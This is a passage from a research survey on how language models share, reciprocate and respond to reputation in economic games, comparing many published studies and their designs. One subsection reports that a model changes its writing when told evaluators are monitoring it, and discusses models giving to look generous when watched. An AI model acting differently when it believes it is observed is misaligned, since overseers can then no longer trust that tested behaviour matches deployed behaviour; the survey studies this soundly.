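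The closest recent evidence comes from Affonso (2026), which tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was the best predictor of how much it cooperated, although the differences between developers were not stable across model generations. These rates can't be converted into weights on other players' payoffs, because cooperation also depends on what a model expects the other player to do and on whether the model reciprocates.

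*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* estimates a utility function for financial risk, rather than for social choices, in twelve models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All twelve were risk-averse. Their rankings of investments were fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences was less so. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model favoured one of those two over the other. If social preferences are unstable in the same way, a model might reliably prefer an equal split even though its estimated β changes with the options offered.

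The same researchers trained an open model to match chosen levels of risk aversion, and it matched them with high precision. Developers could presumably train a model towards a chosen β as well, in which case estimates for one version would be little help in predicting the β of the next.

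## Experiments on reciprocity and reputation in language models

Most of the estimates above come from dictator games, in which the recipient has done nothing beforehand and cannot punish a low offer. These games leave out three reasons for sharing: fear of a refusal, repayment of a kindness, and concern for what an observer will think. Researchers can test for each by comparing two situations that differ in only one respect.

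| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer minus dictator gift | Fear of rejection |
| Trust-game transfer minus dictator gift with the same multiplier | Expected return |
| Amount returned to a trustor minus amount given from the same payoffs when nobody chose them | Reciprocity |
| Gift when watched minus gift in private | Reputation concern |

### Offers that the other player can refuse

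Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, made the first comparison with ten models. They used five stakes, from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and asked each model each version of the question 150 times. The table shows the average ultimatum offer for stakes up to 20,000 rupees.

| Model | Average ultimatum offer | Higher than its dictator gift? |
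|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of offering more to avoid rejection. As a dictator it almost always gave nothing. As a proposer it most often offered one rupee but frequently offered more, and its written reasoning discussed how little it could offer without being refused. In one example it recalled that proposers in experiments tend to offer 30% to 40%, and it used this to predict the responder's behaviour rather than copying the usual answer.

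The five models in the lower half of the table gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish the two games. The instructions may also have contributed to this pattern. Both versions included the point that the smallest offer would earn the proposer the most, but the ultimatum version also included a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept anything. A model influenced by such cues would have had more reason to make a low offer in the ultimatum game.

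A model that offers the same amount in the dictator and ultimatum games may still be sensitive to the risk of rejection. An inequity-averse agent with β above 0.5 gives half as a dictator, so it may have no reason to offer more when the other player can refuse. In *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which compared two early ChatGPT models with tens of thousands of people, GPT-4 offered exactly half in both games, while GPT-3.5 usually offered more when the other player could refuse. Inequity aversion could explain GPT-4's offers, but a model that always answers "half" would make the same ones.

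A proposer who fears rejection can offer a smaller share as the stakes rise, because refusing 10% of a large sum costs the responder more than refusing 10% of a small one. In the original experiment, villagers in northeast India offered smaller shares at higher stakes. Among the ten models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily. Several models' gifts in the dictator game also varied with the stakes. Since the recipient can't refuse a dictator's gift, something other than fear of rejection must explain at least part of these models' sensitivity to stakes.

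Two other changes to the prompt had effects that are hard to reconcile with a stable preference. Nine of the ten models offered less when told that they already had 493 rupees. Inequity aversion predicts larger offers from a richer proposer, or no change if the proposer assumes that the responder is equally rich. A proposer with savings can better afford a refusal, which may explain the smaller offers. Every prompt began by asking the model to respond as if it were human, yet repeating that request at the end raised offers in seven models.

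### Human and AI opponents, and offers above half

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models divide sums from $10 to $10,000, either on their own behalf or as advisers to a human user, with a responder described as either a person or another AI. Average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 68% for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. As the stakes rose, four of the models offered a smaller share, GPT-5 mini offered the same share, and Google's Gemma 3 offered a larger one.

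Offers depended heavily on whether the opponent was a person or an AI, but the direction of the difference varied by model. According to the paper's regressions, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 offered people about half whatever the stakes. When it played for itself against another AI, its offer fell from 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000. Gemma offered people less than it offered AIs on average. Playing for itself, it offered people between 11% of $10 and 29% of $10,000, and when it advised a user facing another person, it recommended no more than about 7%. DeepSeek may have expected an AI to accept less, or it may have put less weight on an AI's payoff. Araujo and Uhlig did not run a dictator game, which could have separated these explanations because an AI recipient could not have refused the offer.

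The models' behavior as responders does not reliably show what they predicted other responders would accept. When DeepSeek advised a person facing an AI, it recommended offering about 10%. As the responder, it accepted no less than 13% to 27%, depending on the stakes, so a user who followed its advice against a copy of the same model would have earned nothing.

Two models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B, offered more than 60% of the sum on average. A third, the larger Llama 3.3, offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI. Neither inequity aversion nor efficiency favours giving away more than half of a fixed sum. Many of the models' explanations mentioned the risk of rejection. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9. But to prefer that offer to an even split, a proposer who only wanted money would have to think the even split had less than a 20% chance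 of acceptance, since a 20% chance of $5 is worth the same as a certain $1.

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human feedback has made these models too polite to bargain, but they did not test the same models before that training. Llama 3.3 cut its offer from about 92% to 20% when it was advising a person about that person's money. This fits the possibility raised earlier that a model's hypothetical winnings have little effect on its choices.

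### Money sent in trust

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, tested language models with James Cox's comparison of the trust game and a version in which the other player cannot return any money. GPT-4 sent $6.90 out of $10 in the trust game and $6.30 in the other version. Expected return therefore accounted for about 9% of what it sent, compared with about 40% for the people in Cox's experiment. Smaller models such as Llama 2 13B didn't send more in the trust game.

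The comparison leaves most of GPT-4's transfer unexplained. The recipient got three dollars for every dollar sent, so altruism, a preference for efficiency, or a habit of sending a little over half could each account for the $6.30. GPT-4 also played as 53 invented people with names, jobs and backgrounds, so the averages describe how it played those characters rather than its default behaviour.

A second test compared trusting a person with taking a gamble with the same 46% chance of success. GPT-4's characters trusted the person 72% of the time and took the gamble 21% of the time, while human participants did so 54% and 29% of the time. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to a prosocial preference. Trusting someone changes that person's payoff, while a gamble affects nobody else, so the characters may have cared about the other player's money. But they may instead have thought it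 rude to show distrust.

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, tested whether expected return affects how much a sender gives by varying the length of the relationship. They used the public chatbots ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. Sender and receiver each began with 12 points, and the sender could transfer 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which the experimenters tripled. In a single round, all three models sent about half, much as people did. People sent more when they knew they would play six rounds with the same partner, but ChatGPT-4 and Bard did not. Claude increased its transfer from about 50% to over 60%, but this increase disappeared when a die roll could end the game early.

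On this evidence, expected return did little to motivate these models. But each model played against itself and produced 30 one-shot games, or five repeated ones, in response to a single request. The same model therefore wrote both the sender's and the receiver's moves in one conversation, and it is unclear what either player could expect from the other.

Asking the models to play as selfish or unselfish people changed the amounts sent and returned 2 to 2.5 times as much as switching from one model to another did. The table shows the results for a single round.

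| Model | Selfish: sent | Selfish: returned | Unselfish: sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 7% | 73% |
| Claude | 20% | 0% | 87% |
| Bard | 49% | 17% | 66% |

As unselfish receivers, the three models returned between 37% and 50% of their points. Returns are easier to interpret than transfers here, because a transfer can also be a selfish investment.

### Is the money returned out of reciprocity?

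Without a persona, the models returned 23% to 32% of their points in a single round, compared with 17% for people. This could be gratitude, but a receiver might also share simply because the tripled transfer left it richer than the sender.

Even a receiver who returns more after a larger transfer need not be reciprocating. In the game used by Ou and colleagues, an inequity-averse receiver with β above 0.5 would equalise the final payoffs:

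| Sender transfers | Sender has left | Receiver has | Return that equalises payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 8 (33%) |
| 8 | 4 | 36 | 16 (44%) |
| 12 | 0 | 48 | 24 (50%) |

From the smallest transfer in the table to the largest, this receiver's return rises by 2.5 percentage points for every additional 10 percentage points of the endowment that the sender transfers. Human receivers in the repeated game raised theirs by about 3 points. Claude raised its return by 1 point, Bard by 0.3, and ChatGPT-4 by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. These models barely responded to the transfer, which looks more like a rule of returning a fixed share than like strong reciprocity or strong inequity aversion.

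GPT-4's behaviour in the experiments by Mei and colleagues is harder to explain by inequity aversion. When the possible investment was small, the model returned the original sum plus half the profit. If an investor with $100 sends $10, the receiver gets $30 and the investor still has $90. An inequity-averse receiver who started with nothing would keep all $30, but GPT-4 would return $20. This fits reciprocity, but it also fits the business custom of repaying capital and splitting the profit.

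GPT-4 also retaliated in a five-round prisoner's dilemma. It cooperated in the first round in 92% of sessions, and in all of those sessions it switched to defection if the other player had defected. This behavior is consistent with both punishing an unkind act and self-protection by a player who expects another defection.

Measuring reciprocity directly requires keeping the payoffs the same while removing the other player's decision, as the human experiments with random offers and assigned starting payoffs did. None of these model studies includes that control for receivers or responders, though adding it would take only a small change to the prompt. For example, the model could hold 36 points and the other player 4, either because that player chose to send 8 or because a computer assigned the amounts. Reciprocity is whatever the model gives in the first case beyond what it gives in the second,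 which is plain sharing.

The same gap affects the study of rejected offers. In the experiments by Araujo and Uhlig, the lowest share that a model would accept averaged 0.2% for GPT-5 mini, 10% for Llama 3.3 and 47% for Mistral. If models refused only out of inequity aversion, these averages would imply α values of roughly 0, 0.13 and 7. But a model may also refuse in order to punish the proposer. Describing the proposer as an AI doesn't rule this out, because an AI proposer still chooses its offer. DeepSeek's minimum was about 6 percentage points higher for human proposers than for AI ones, while Llama 3.3's was about 15 points lower.

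### Telling a model that someone is watching

Few experiments have varied whether a model is observed while it shares money in a game. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave significantly more in the dictator game when told that a game host would witness its choice, and that it also gave more when asked to explain its decision. Both changes add an audience, so a concern for reputation could account for the increased giving. But an explanation also lets the model mention fairness, and a watching host may suggest that the experimenter hopes for a generous answer. GPT-4 already gave half without an audience, so a concern for social approval would have given it little reason to give more.

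Newer models do respond to being told they are observed, at least in how they write. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates among copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious. They measured vocabulary variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Between the first and last rounds, this ratio rose by 24% to 25% when agents were told that evaluators were monitoring the debate, and by 22% when the monitor was an automated auditor. It rose by 18% when university researchers were only the intended audience, and agents in that condition wrote longer messages instead.

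The experiment shows that a notice about monitoring can affect a recent model's output, but it measured style in debates where the models had no money to give. The richer vocabulary under observation therefore doesn't imply that models would give more when observed. The difference between human and automated monitors is also small for a study with only 20 debates in each condition.

### Why a null result would prove little

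When a model gives the same amount after an experimenter promises it privacy, the result rules out reputation concern only if the model believed the promise. Suppose giving half means giving up 5 units, and looking generous is worth 8 units to the model if anyone sees the choice. When the prompt says that someone is watching, the reputational benefit is 8. If the model still thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will read a supposedly private answer, the expected benefit is 7.2. Both benefits exceed 5, so the model gives half each time, as it would if it followed a fixed rule and didn't care about its image.

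Training could produce the same pattern without any belief about observers. A model trained on human approval may learn to answer as though someone were judging it, whatever the prompt says about privacy, in which case the "private" condition would not remove the influence of an audience. This also limits what we can infer from the experiments by Polachek and colleagues, whose instructions always promised confidentiality. DeepSeek-R1's refusal to share as a dictator is good evidence that it wasn't trying to look generous, but the other models could still have given in order to look generous.

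A more informative test would keep the observer but change what the observer admires. A model that always tries to impress whoever is watching should give less if the observer values thrift. A norm-follower might also give less if the observer's standards changed what seemed appropriate, so the experimenter would need separate appropriateness ratings to tell the two apart.

### When a good reputation pays

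Experiments can also let reputation affect later earnings. In the donation game, one player can pay a cost *c* to give another a larger benefit *b*. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't repay the favour, but third parties may later help a player known to have helped others. Economists and biologists call this indirect reciprocity.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) told eight models to maximise their own long-term reward and had them play this game repeatedly, alternating between giving and receiving. If helping now secures help in the next round, the helper gives up *c* now for a later benefit worth γ*b* now, where γ is the present value of one unit received next round. Helping can therefore be rational for a selfish player when γ*b* is at least *c*, provided that the game has no known end and other players can learn what happened. If nobody else can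 learn what happened, a selfish player should never help.

In that private version, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 36%. Zhu and colleagues then let recipients broadcast a message about how the donor had behaved, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Cooperation increased, and agents stopped helping those with bad reputations. Models trained to reason at length responded most to incentives, cooperating when reputation made it worthwhile and otherwise withholding help.

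These results show that models can use reputation strategically when told to pursue their own interest. They leave open whether reputation explains sharing when the prompt gives no such goal. GPT-4o Mini's help in the private version is more relevant to that question, since helping went against the model's instructions and could not improve its reputation. The model may have put weight on the recipient's payoff, cooperated out of habit, or failed to work out the incentives.

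### What earns a good reputation

Seeking a good reputation requires some idea of what observers approve of. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models a set of 43,200 short scenarios in which one person (the donor) helps or refuses to help another (the recipient). Each prompt described the recipient's reputation as good or bad, and the model had to label the donor good or bad. Theorists of indirect reciprocity have named four rules for judging the donor. Under all four, helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad, but the rules differ when the recipient is bad.

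| Rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image score | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |

Twenty of the 21 models largely agreed about good recipients. With bad recipients, most fell between image score and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. The judgements of nearly all the models also varied with the gender and culture suggested by the names, and even more with the story's setting. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* has since extended this kind of test to three-player games with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

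The rule for judging players strongly affects how much they cooperate. Pires and colleagues simulated populations in which everyone shared the same opinion of each player. Their cooperation index (maximum 1) was about 0.96 under stern judging, 0.75 under simple standing, 0.51 under image score and 0.24 under shunning. When players formed private opinions that could conflict, Llama 3.3's rule produced almost no cooperation.

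The rules also suggest a test of reputation concern that doesn't assume observers always admire generosity. If concern for reputation affects a model's giving, and the model expects observers to judge as it does, being watched should make a model that uses image scoring help a disreputable recipient more and a model that uses stern judging help less. A simple weight on the recipient's payoff would not produce these opposite effects. Pires and colleagues asked the models only to judge other people's conduct, so it remains unknown whether the models would follow the same rules when acting as donors themselves.

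## Tests that pit payoffs against the familiar answer

When a language model gives the usual answer to a well-known experiment, it may be working from the payoffs or repeating what it has read. An experimenter can separate the two by changing the payoffs so that they no longer favour the usual answer, while keeping the game recognisable. The model should then change its choice only if it is working from the payoffs.

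Solutions to the standard games appear in textbooks, research papers and exam answers, so a model can retrieve one without calculating anything. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) gives this as a reason to expect scripted answers and proposes testing models on new games, after checking that their payoffs and names do not appear in the major public training datasets.

A famous game can have two familiar answers. In the textbook solution to the ultimatum game, the responder should accept any positive offer, while published experiments show that people often refuse offers below about 30%. Teo predicts that models will retrieve the textbook solution. But in the studies Teo reviews, models divided money more fairly than people do, which puts them further from that solution than people are. Researchers testing for scripts therefore have to specify which familiar answer they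 are looking for.

### Reversing the prisoner's dilemma

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, ran a simple version of the test on GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo. In the ordinary repeated game, two players who cooperate serve one year in prison each, and two who defect serve three. A lone defector goes free while the other player serves five years. Ong then swapped the consequences of the two actions, so that "defect" did what "cooperate" had done. The table shows how often each model chose "defect" in the first round, before and after the swap, with 20 runs per condition.

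| Wording | GPT-4o, reasoning first | GPT-4o, answer only | Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | Mistral-Nemo, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the game | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| No name, same action labels | 0% → 35% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 15% | 0% → 0% |
| Actions called X and Y (share choosing Y) | 5% → 100% | 25% → 70% | 11% → 75% | 0% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, both models always chose "cooperate", even after the swap had made it the action that could send the other player to prison for five years. The swap changed only which word went with which outcome, so no stable weight on either player's outcome could produce "cooperate" both before and after it. Both models also recommended tit-for-tat in their reasoning, the well-known strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player, which together with their choices is strong evidence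 that they were following a script.

With neutral labels, both models mostly switched to whichever letter now had the cooperative consequences. This was not simple selfishness, because a player who cared only about its own payoff in the first round would have chosen the other letter. But in a repeated game, a selfish player can also cooperate on the first move to encourage later cooperation. GPT-4o still identified Y as "cooperation" in its reasoning, so it may have recognised the game from its payoffs and applied the same strategy. The neutral version also replaced years in prison with dollars lost, so the labels were not the only change. The foreign-exchange version of the dictator game likewise changed more than the wording.

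### Four versions of each game

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, applied payoff reversal to more games and models. The test suite, SILICA, includes the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, several bargaining games, a game of choosing numbers, and a naming game in which 24 agents try to settle on a shared name. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 9,115 runs. The games came in four versions:

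- C0 is the standard game.
- C1 has a new cover story and new action names, but the same payoffs.
- C2 has a new surface and different numbers.
- C3 has payoffs that make the well-known result unprofitable.

In C3, cooperation is always the more profitable action in the prisoner's dilemma, and agents in the naming game earn points by choosing different names. In the ultimatum game, the players split 100 points, and a responder who refuses an offer gets 40 points instead of zero. A responder trying to earn the most points should therefore refuse offers below 40 and accept offers above 40.

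Bin Tareaf classifies a model by *v*, the share of its decisions that fit the new payoffs. The model counts as following the payoffs if *v* is at least 0.70, as following the script if *v* is at most 0.30, and as mixed in between.

In the ultimatum game, only offers between 30 and 40 points can show whether a model follows the human habit or the new incentive, because a model following either one would refuse lower offers and accept higher ones. At first, each model received offers from a copy of itself, and seven of the nine models never faced an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, and repeated each 20 times. Two of the offers, 33 and 37, were between 30 and 40.

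The classification rule works poorly on this schedule. A responder that refused every offer up to 30 and accepted the rest would choose profitably on seven of the nine offers, or 78%, and would count as following the payoffs even though it used the human threshold. Refusing nearly every offer can also produce a high score, so Bin Tareaf compares the models' thresholds instead.

| Model | Threshold when refusal began to pay 40 |
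|---|---|
| R1-Distill | Refused 10 to 37, accepted 40 and above |
| Qwen3-14B | Rose from 25 to 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rose from 33 to 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | Had none before; appeared at 30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fell from 33 to 10 |
| Mistral-7B | Fell from 50 to 45 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma-2 | Did not move |
| Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 | Had none |

Bin Tareaf counts only R1-Distill as having placed its threshold where the incentive required. Its choices fitted the payoffs 98% of the time, compared with a group median of 61%. Bin Tareaf judges that Qwen2.5-7B fell short, although refusing exactly 40 would lose nothing, because refusal also paid 40. Mistral's threshold moved closer to 40, but this was the wrong direction, because a larger reward for refusing should never make a model less willing to refuse.

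Qwen3-32B shows the clearest sign of following the human script. It had no refusal threshold in the ordinary game. When refusing paid 40 points, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though refusing would have earned it 7 and 3 points more. The human threshold of about a third fits this pattern much better than the new payoffs do.

R1-Distill was the only model in the group with reasoning training, which suggests that such training helps a model respond to the payoffs it is given. One model isn't enough to establish this, and R1-Distill completed only part of the test suite, with three runs in each standard one-shot game. It was also trained to imitate a larger reasoning model. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

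### Following payoffs can be selfish

Suppose that the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal. Accepting an offer then divides 100 points between the players, while refusing it gives the responder 40 and destroys the other 60. The utility functions introduced earlier imply these lowest acceptable offers:

| Responder | Refusal pays 0 | Refusal pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Any positive offer | 40 |
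| Altruist, *w* = 0.2 | Any positive offer | 25 |
| Altruist, *w* = 0.4 | Any positive offer | Any positive offer |
| Inequity-averse, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 | 25 | 39 |
| Script based on human refusals | 30 | 30 |

When refusal pays 40, a purely selfish responder would make the same choices as R1-Distill. So would the inequity-averse responder in the table, because its threshold of 39 lies between the offers of 37 and 40. The test can therefore detect some scripted answers, but following the payoffs is not evidence that a model cares about others. The same is true of C3 in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating is also the selfish choice.

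Failing to follow the payoffs doesn't rule out concern for others either. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when a refusal would have paid 40. Bin Tareaf treats this as a failure to respond to the situation, but an altruist with *w* above one third would also accept everything, because accepting 10 brings the proposer 90. Or Qwen3-8B may have been following the textbook script of accepting any positive offer.

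Changing what the proposer gets after a refusal would help separate these explanations. If the proposer received 60 points, the altruist with *w* = 0.2 would raise its threshold from 25 to 40, while the selfish responder's would stay at 40.

### Other traces of memory

Qwen3-32B also seemed to follow a script in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary game, when the other player can no longer retaliate. In C3, defecting never benefits the player, yet Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds and defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of the ten models that Bin Tareaf could assess showed this endgame effect.

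The same model came closest to the human results in the 11–20 game, where each player requests 11 to 20 points and earns a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. A close match with human data may therefore reflect recall, although a larger model may also reason better about what others will choose. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) raised a similar concern after models failed to reproduce human choices in unfamiliar versions of this game.

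Models often recognise famous experiments. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, found that leading models identified the underlying social experiment in 47.6% of cases. But when Bin Tareaf asked models separately whether they recognised each game, their answers did not predict how they behaved. Asking a model whether it knows the experiment therefore cannot replace changing the payoffs.

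The layout of a prompt can also make agents appear to recall a known answer. In the naming game, every agent saw the same ten names in the same order, and agents in several models agreed on the first name in the list from the first interaction. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that they were reproducing a known result instead of negotiating. When each agent saw its own random order, seven of eight models still always reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, which suggests that the shared order had hidden some real negotiation.

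### The same payoffs in different words

A counterpart to payoff reversal is to keep the payoffs fixed and change their presentation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. Cooperation based on a preference about outcomes, a norm, or a memory of the usual result should not change with the order, so much of these two models' cooperation depended on a more superficial feature of the prompt.

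Moral labels are a more meaningful change because they may alter what seems appropriate. Bin Tareaf relabelled the actions as acting fairly or exploiting, and grouped this change with others that add content, such as a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step. Changes that added content significantly affected behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, compared with 8 of 71 for changes that only presented the same information differently.

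Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested how labels affect cooperation in four newer models, each playing a copy of itself for ten rounds. They compared standard labels, moral labels and labels that emphasised risk. The largest difference in cooperation between any two sets of labels was 19.3 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 9.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The Gemini difference could be chance. Changing the format of GPT-5.2's strategic persona had a much larger effect, cutting cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%. These models responded to labels, as people do in relabelling experiments, but their sensitivity to format makes it hard to attribute the response to norms.

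Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, used a broader set of descriptions, writing 40 versions of each of seven games and varying the payoffs within every version. Using some of the versions, they fitted a formula that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs, then compared it with one fitted directly to a held-out version. Their measure of the discrepancy runs from 0, for no difference, to 1.

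| Game | Average discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Choice between lotteries | 0.052 |
| Public goods game | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.480 |
| Dictator game | 0.525 |
| Trust game | 0.525 |

The measure gives a worst case, so 0.525 does not mean that gifts changed by half. Still, the ranking counts against a stable weight on other people's payoffs, because results carried over worst in the games used to measure that weight. It also counts against a single script, such as always giving half, which would have carried over well. Different descriptions may have led the models to follow different norms or scripts, but Dong and colleagues did not collect the appropriateness ratings that could show which. Asking models to reason first reduced the discrepancy on average but increased it by about a fifth in the ultimatum game. The models in these averages were small or old, the newest being GPT-4.1-nano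 and Gemma 3.

### When the moral choice costs money

A script and a norm can lead to the same action. But a script should have less effect as a situation looks less like a known experiment, while norm compliance should also appear in settings that look nothing like a laboratory game.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in MoralSim, a simulation that places a repeated prisoner's dilemma or public goods game in one of three business stories. In the first, two partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings, and each can gain by misreporting. In the second, rival companies can gain an advantage by neglecting their users' privacy. In the third, rival manufacturers can save money by polluting. Each game also has a neutral version with no moral story, and the prompts give the models no explicit goal.

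The opponent always cooperated or always defected. In some runs, the game ended early if the model's payoff fell too low. The table shows average cooperation, measured as the share of rounds in which the model cooperated or the share of its endowment that it contributed.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
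| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Cooperation rose in all nine models even though it cost them money. A script for the prisoner's dilemma can't easily explain this, because the stories made the games look less like the published experiments. The rise also doesn't look like a reaction to minor changes in phrasing. When Backmann and colleagues reworded two of their setups, cooperation by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average.

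Concern for others is a more serious alternative explanation, because pollution and privacy violations harm people outside the game. But most models cooperated most in the contract story, where, as in the neutral game, only the other player loses. A norm of honouring contracts can explain this increase over the neutral game, but concern for outsiders can't. However, the contract story also made the players partners instead of competitors, which may itself have encouraged cooperation.

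The results therefore support norm compliance more than scripts, but the norm's influence was limited. All nine models cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game, as we would expect if they weighed appropriateness against payoff. Qwen3-235B and the two DeepSeek models mostly took the profitable action even when the story made it wrong.

### How training changes what models expect of people

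If models have learned norms, the training after pretraining is a likely source, because it rewards answers people approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model, which had only been pretrained, and an aligned version that the same developer had trained further. For 10,050 decisions people had made in games, they measured how well the probabilities each model assigned to the possible choices tracked what people did.

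In games with several rounds, base models predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The games were bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation, and repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. Base models still won by about five to one when both models in a pair received the same prompt format, so format does not explain the result.

The aligned models did better where there was no history to consider, winning 57 comparisons to 14 in one-shot games and 62 to 28 in choices between lotteries. Even within bargaining games, aligned models won the first round by 61 to 32, but base models won the later rounds by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment shifts a model's predictions towards behaviour that people endorse and away from things they actually do, such as bluffing and retaliating.

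Much of the evidence on sharing comes from aligned models in one-shot games, so this finding fits the idea that these models share partly because people approve of sharing. But Shapira and colleagues measured models' predictions of what people would do, and a model may predict generosity without acting generously itself. One-shot games are also common in training text, so alignment may instead have strengthened recall of textbook answers.

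The word "normative" also covers two standards, Nash equilibrium and social approval, that conflict in the dictator game. The aligned models' predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. If players are selfish, the equilibrium is to give nothing, while social approval favours sharing. To find out whether alignment makes models share, researchers would have to let both models in each pair play the game themselves.

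### Can a model learn a new norm?

Norms about contracts, privacy and fairness appear throughout a model's training data, so a model could follow them without being able to work out what an unfamiliar group considers appropriate. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) call the ability to work this out normative competence, and they tested it with rules that models were unlikely to have encountered.

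In one experiment, a newcomer joined two other agents to discuss difficult exam questions. The group enforced a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". The newcomer had to learn the rule by watching and taking part. If it broke the rule, the others answered only "No response." If it followed the rule, they shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly.

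A record of the last ten discussions was not enough for a newcomer to match the group's behaviour, even when the newcomer used Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component that edited newcomers' messages to fit the group's behaviour. Newcomers did better with it, though success varied with the model and the type of rule.

They then gave individual group members habits that nobody enforced. Newcomers copied these habits along with the rule, and the newcomers that followed the rule best also tended to copy the most habits. In one case the rule required a single symbol, but the newcomer's component inferred that every message also needed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

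Agents kept copying habits even when this left them less room to answer. Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced wordy habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. When Gemma 4 31B powered the added component, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. Children also copy unnecessary actions, but in earlier research they did so less when copying had a downside.

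Wynn and colleagues' rules concerned style, not dividing money. If the same weakness affects sharing, a model placed in a group with unfamiliar customs might copy how the other members divide money, whether or not the group requires it. An experimenter who saw only those divisions could easily mistake imitation for norm compliance.

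## Whether measured preferences predict behaviour elsewhere

If a fitted utility function measures a preference, it should also predict what the model does in a different game, which is a harder test than fitting the first one. Suppose a model always gives away 50 of 100 units. A β of 0.6 fits those gifts perfectly and would also predict any held-out gifts from the same game. But in the trust game described earlier, the same β implies that a trustee holding 24 units should return 8 to a trustor who has 8 left. That prediction would fail if the model were following the rule "hand over half", because it would return 12.

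A prediction can fail because the model has no stable preference or because the estimation method misread a real one. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to test the method on agents whose preferences are already known. Two recent studies tried to create such agents, one by describing the preferences in a prompt and the other by training a model on them.

### A formula for preferences and mistakes

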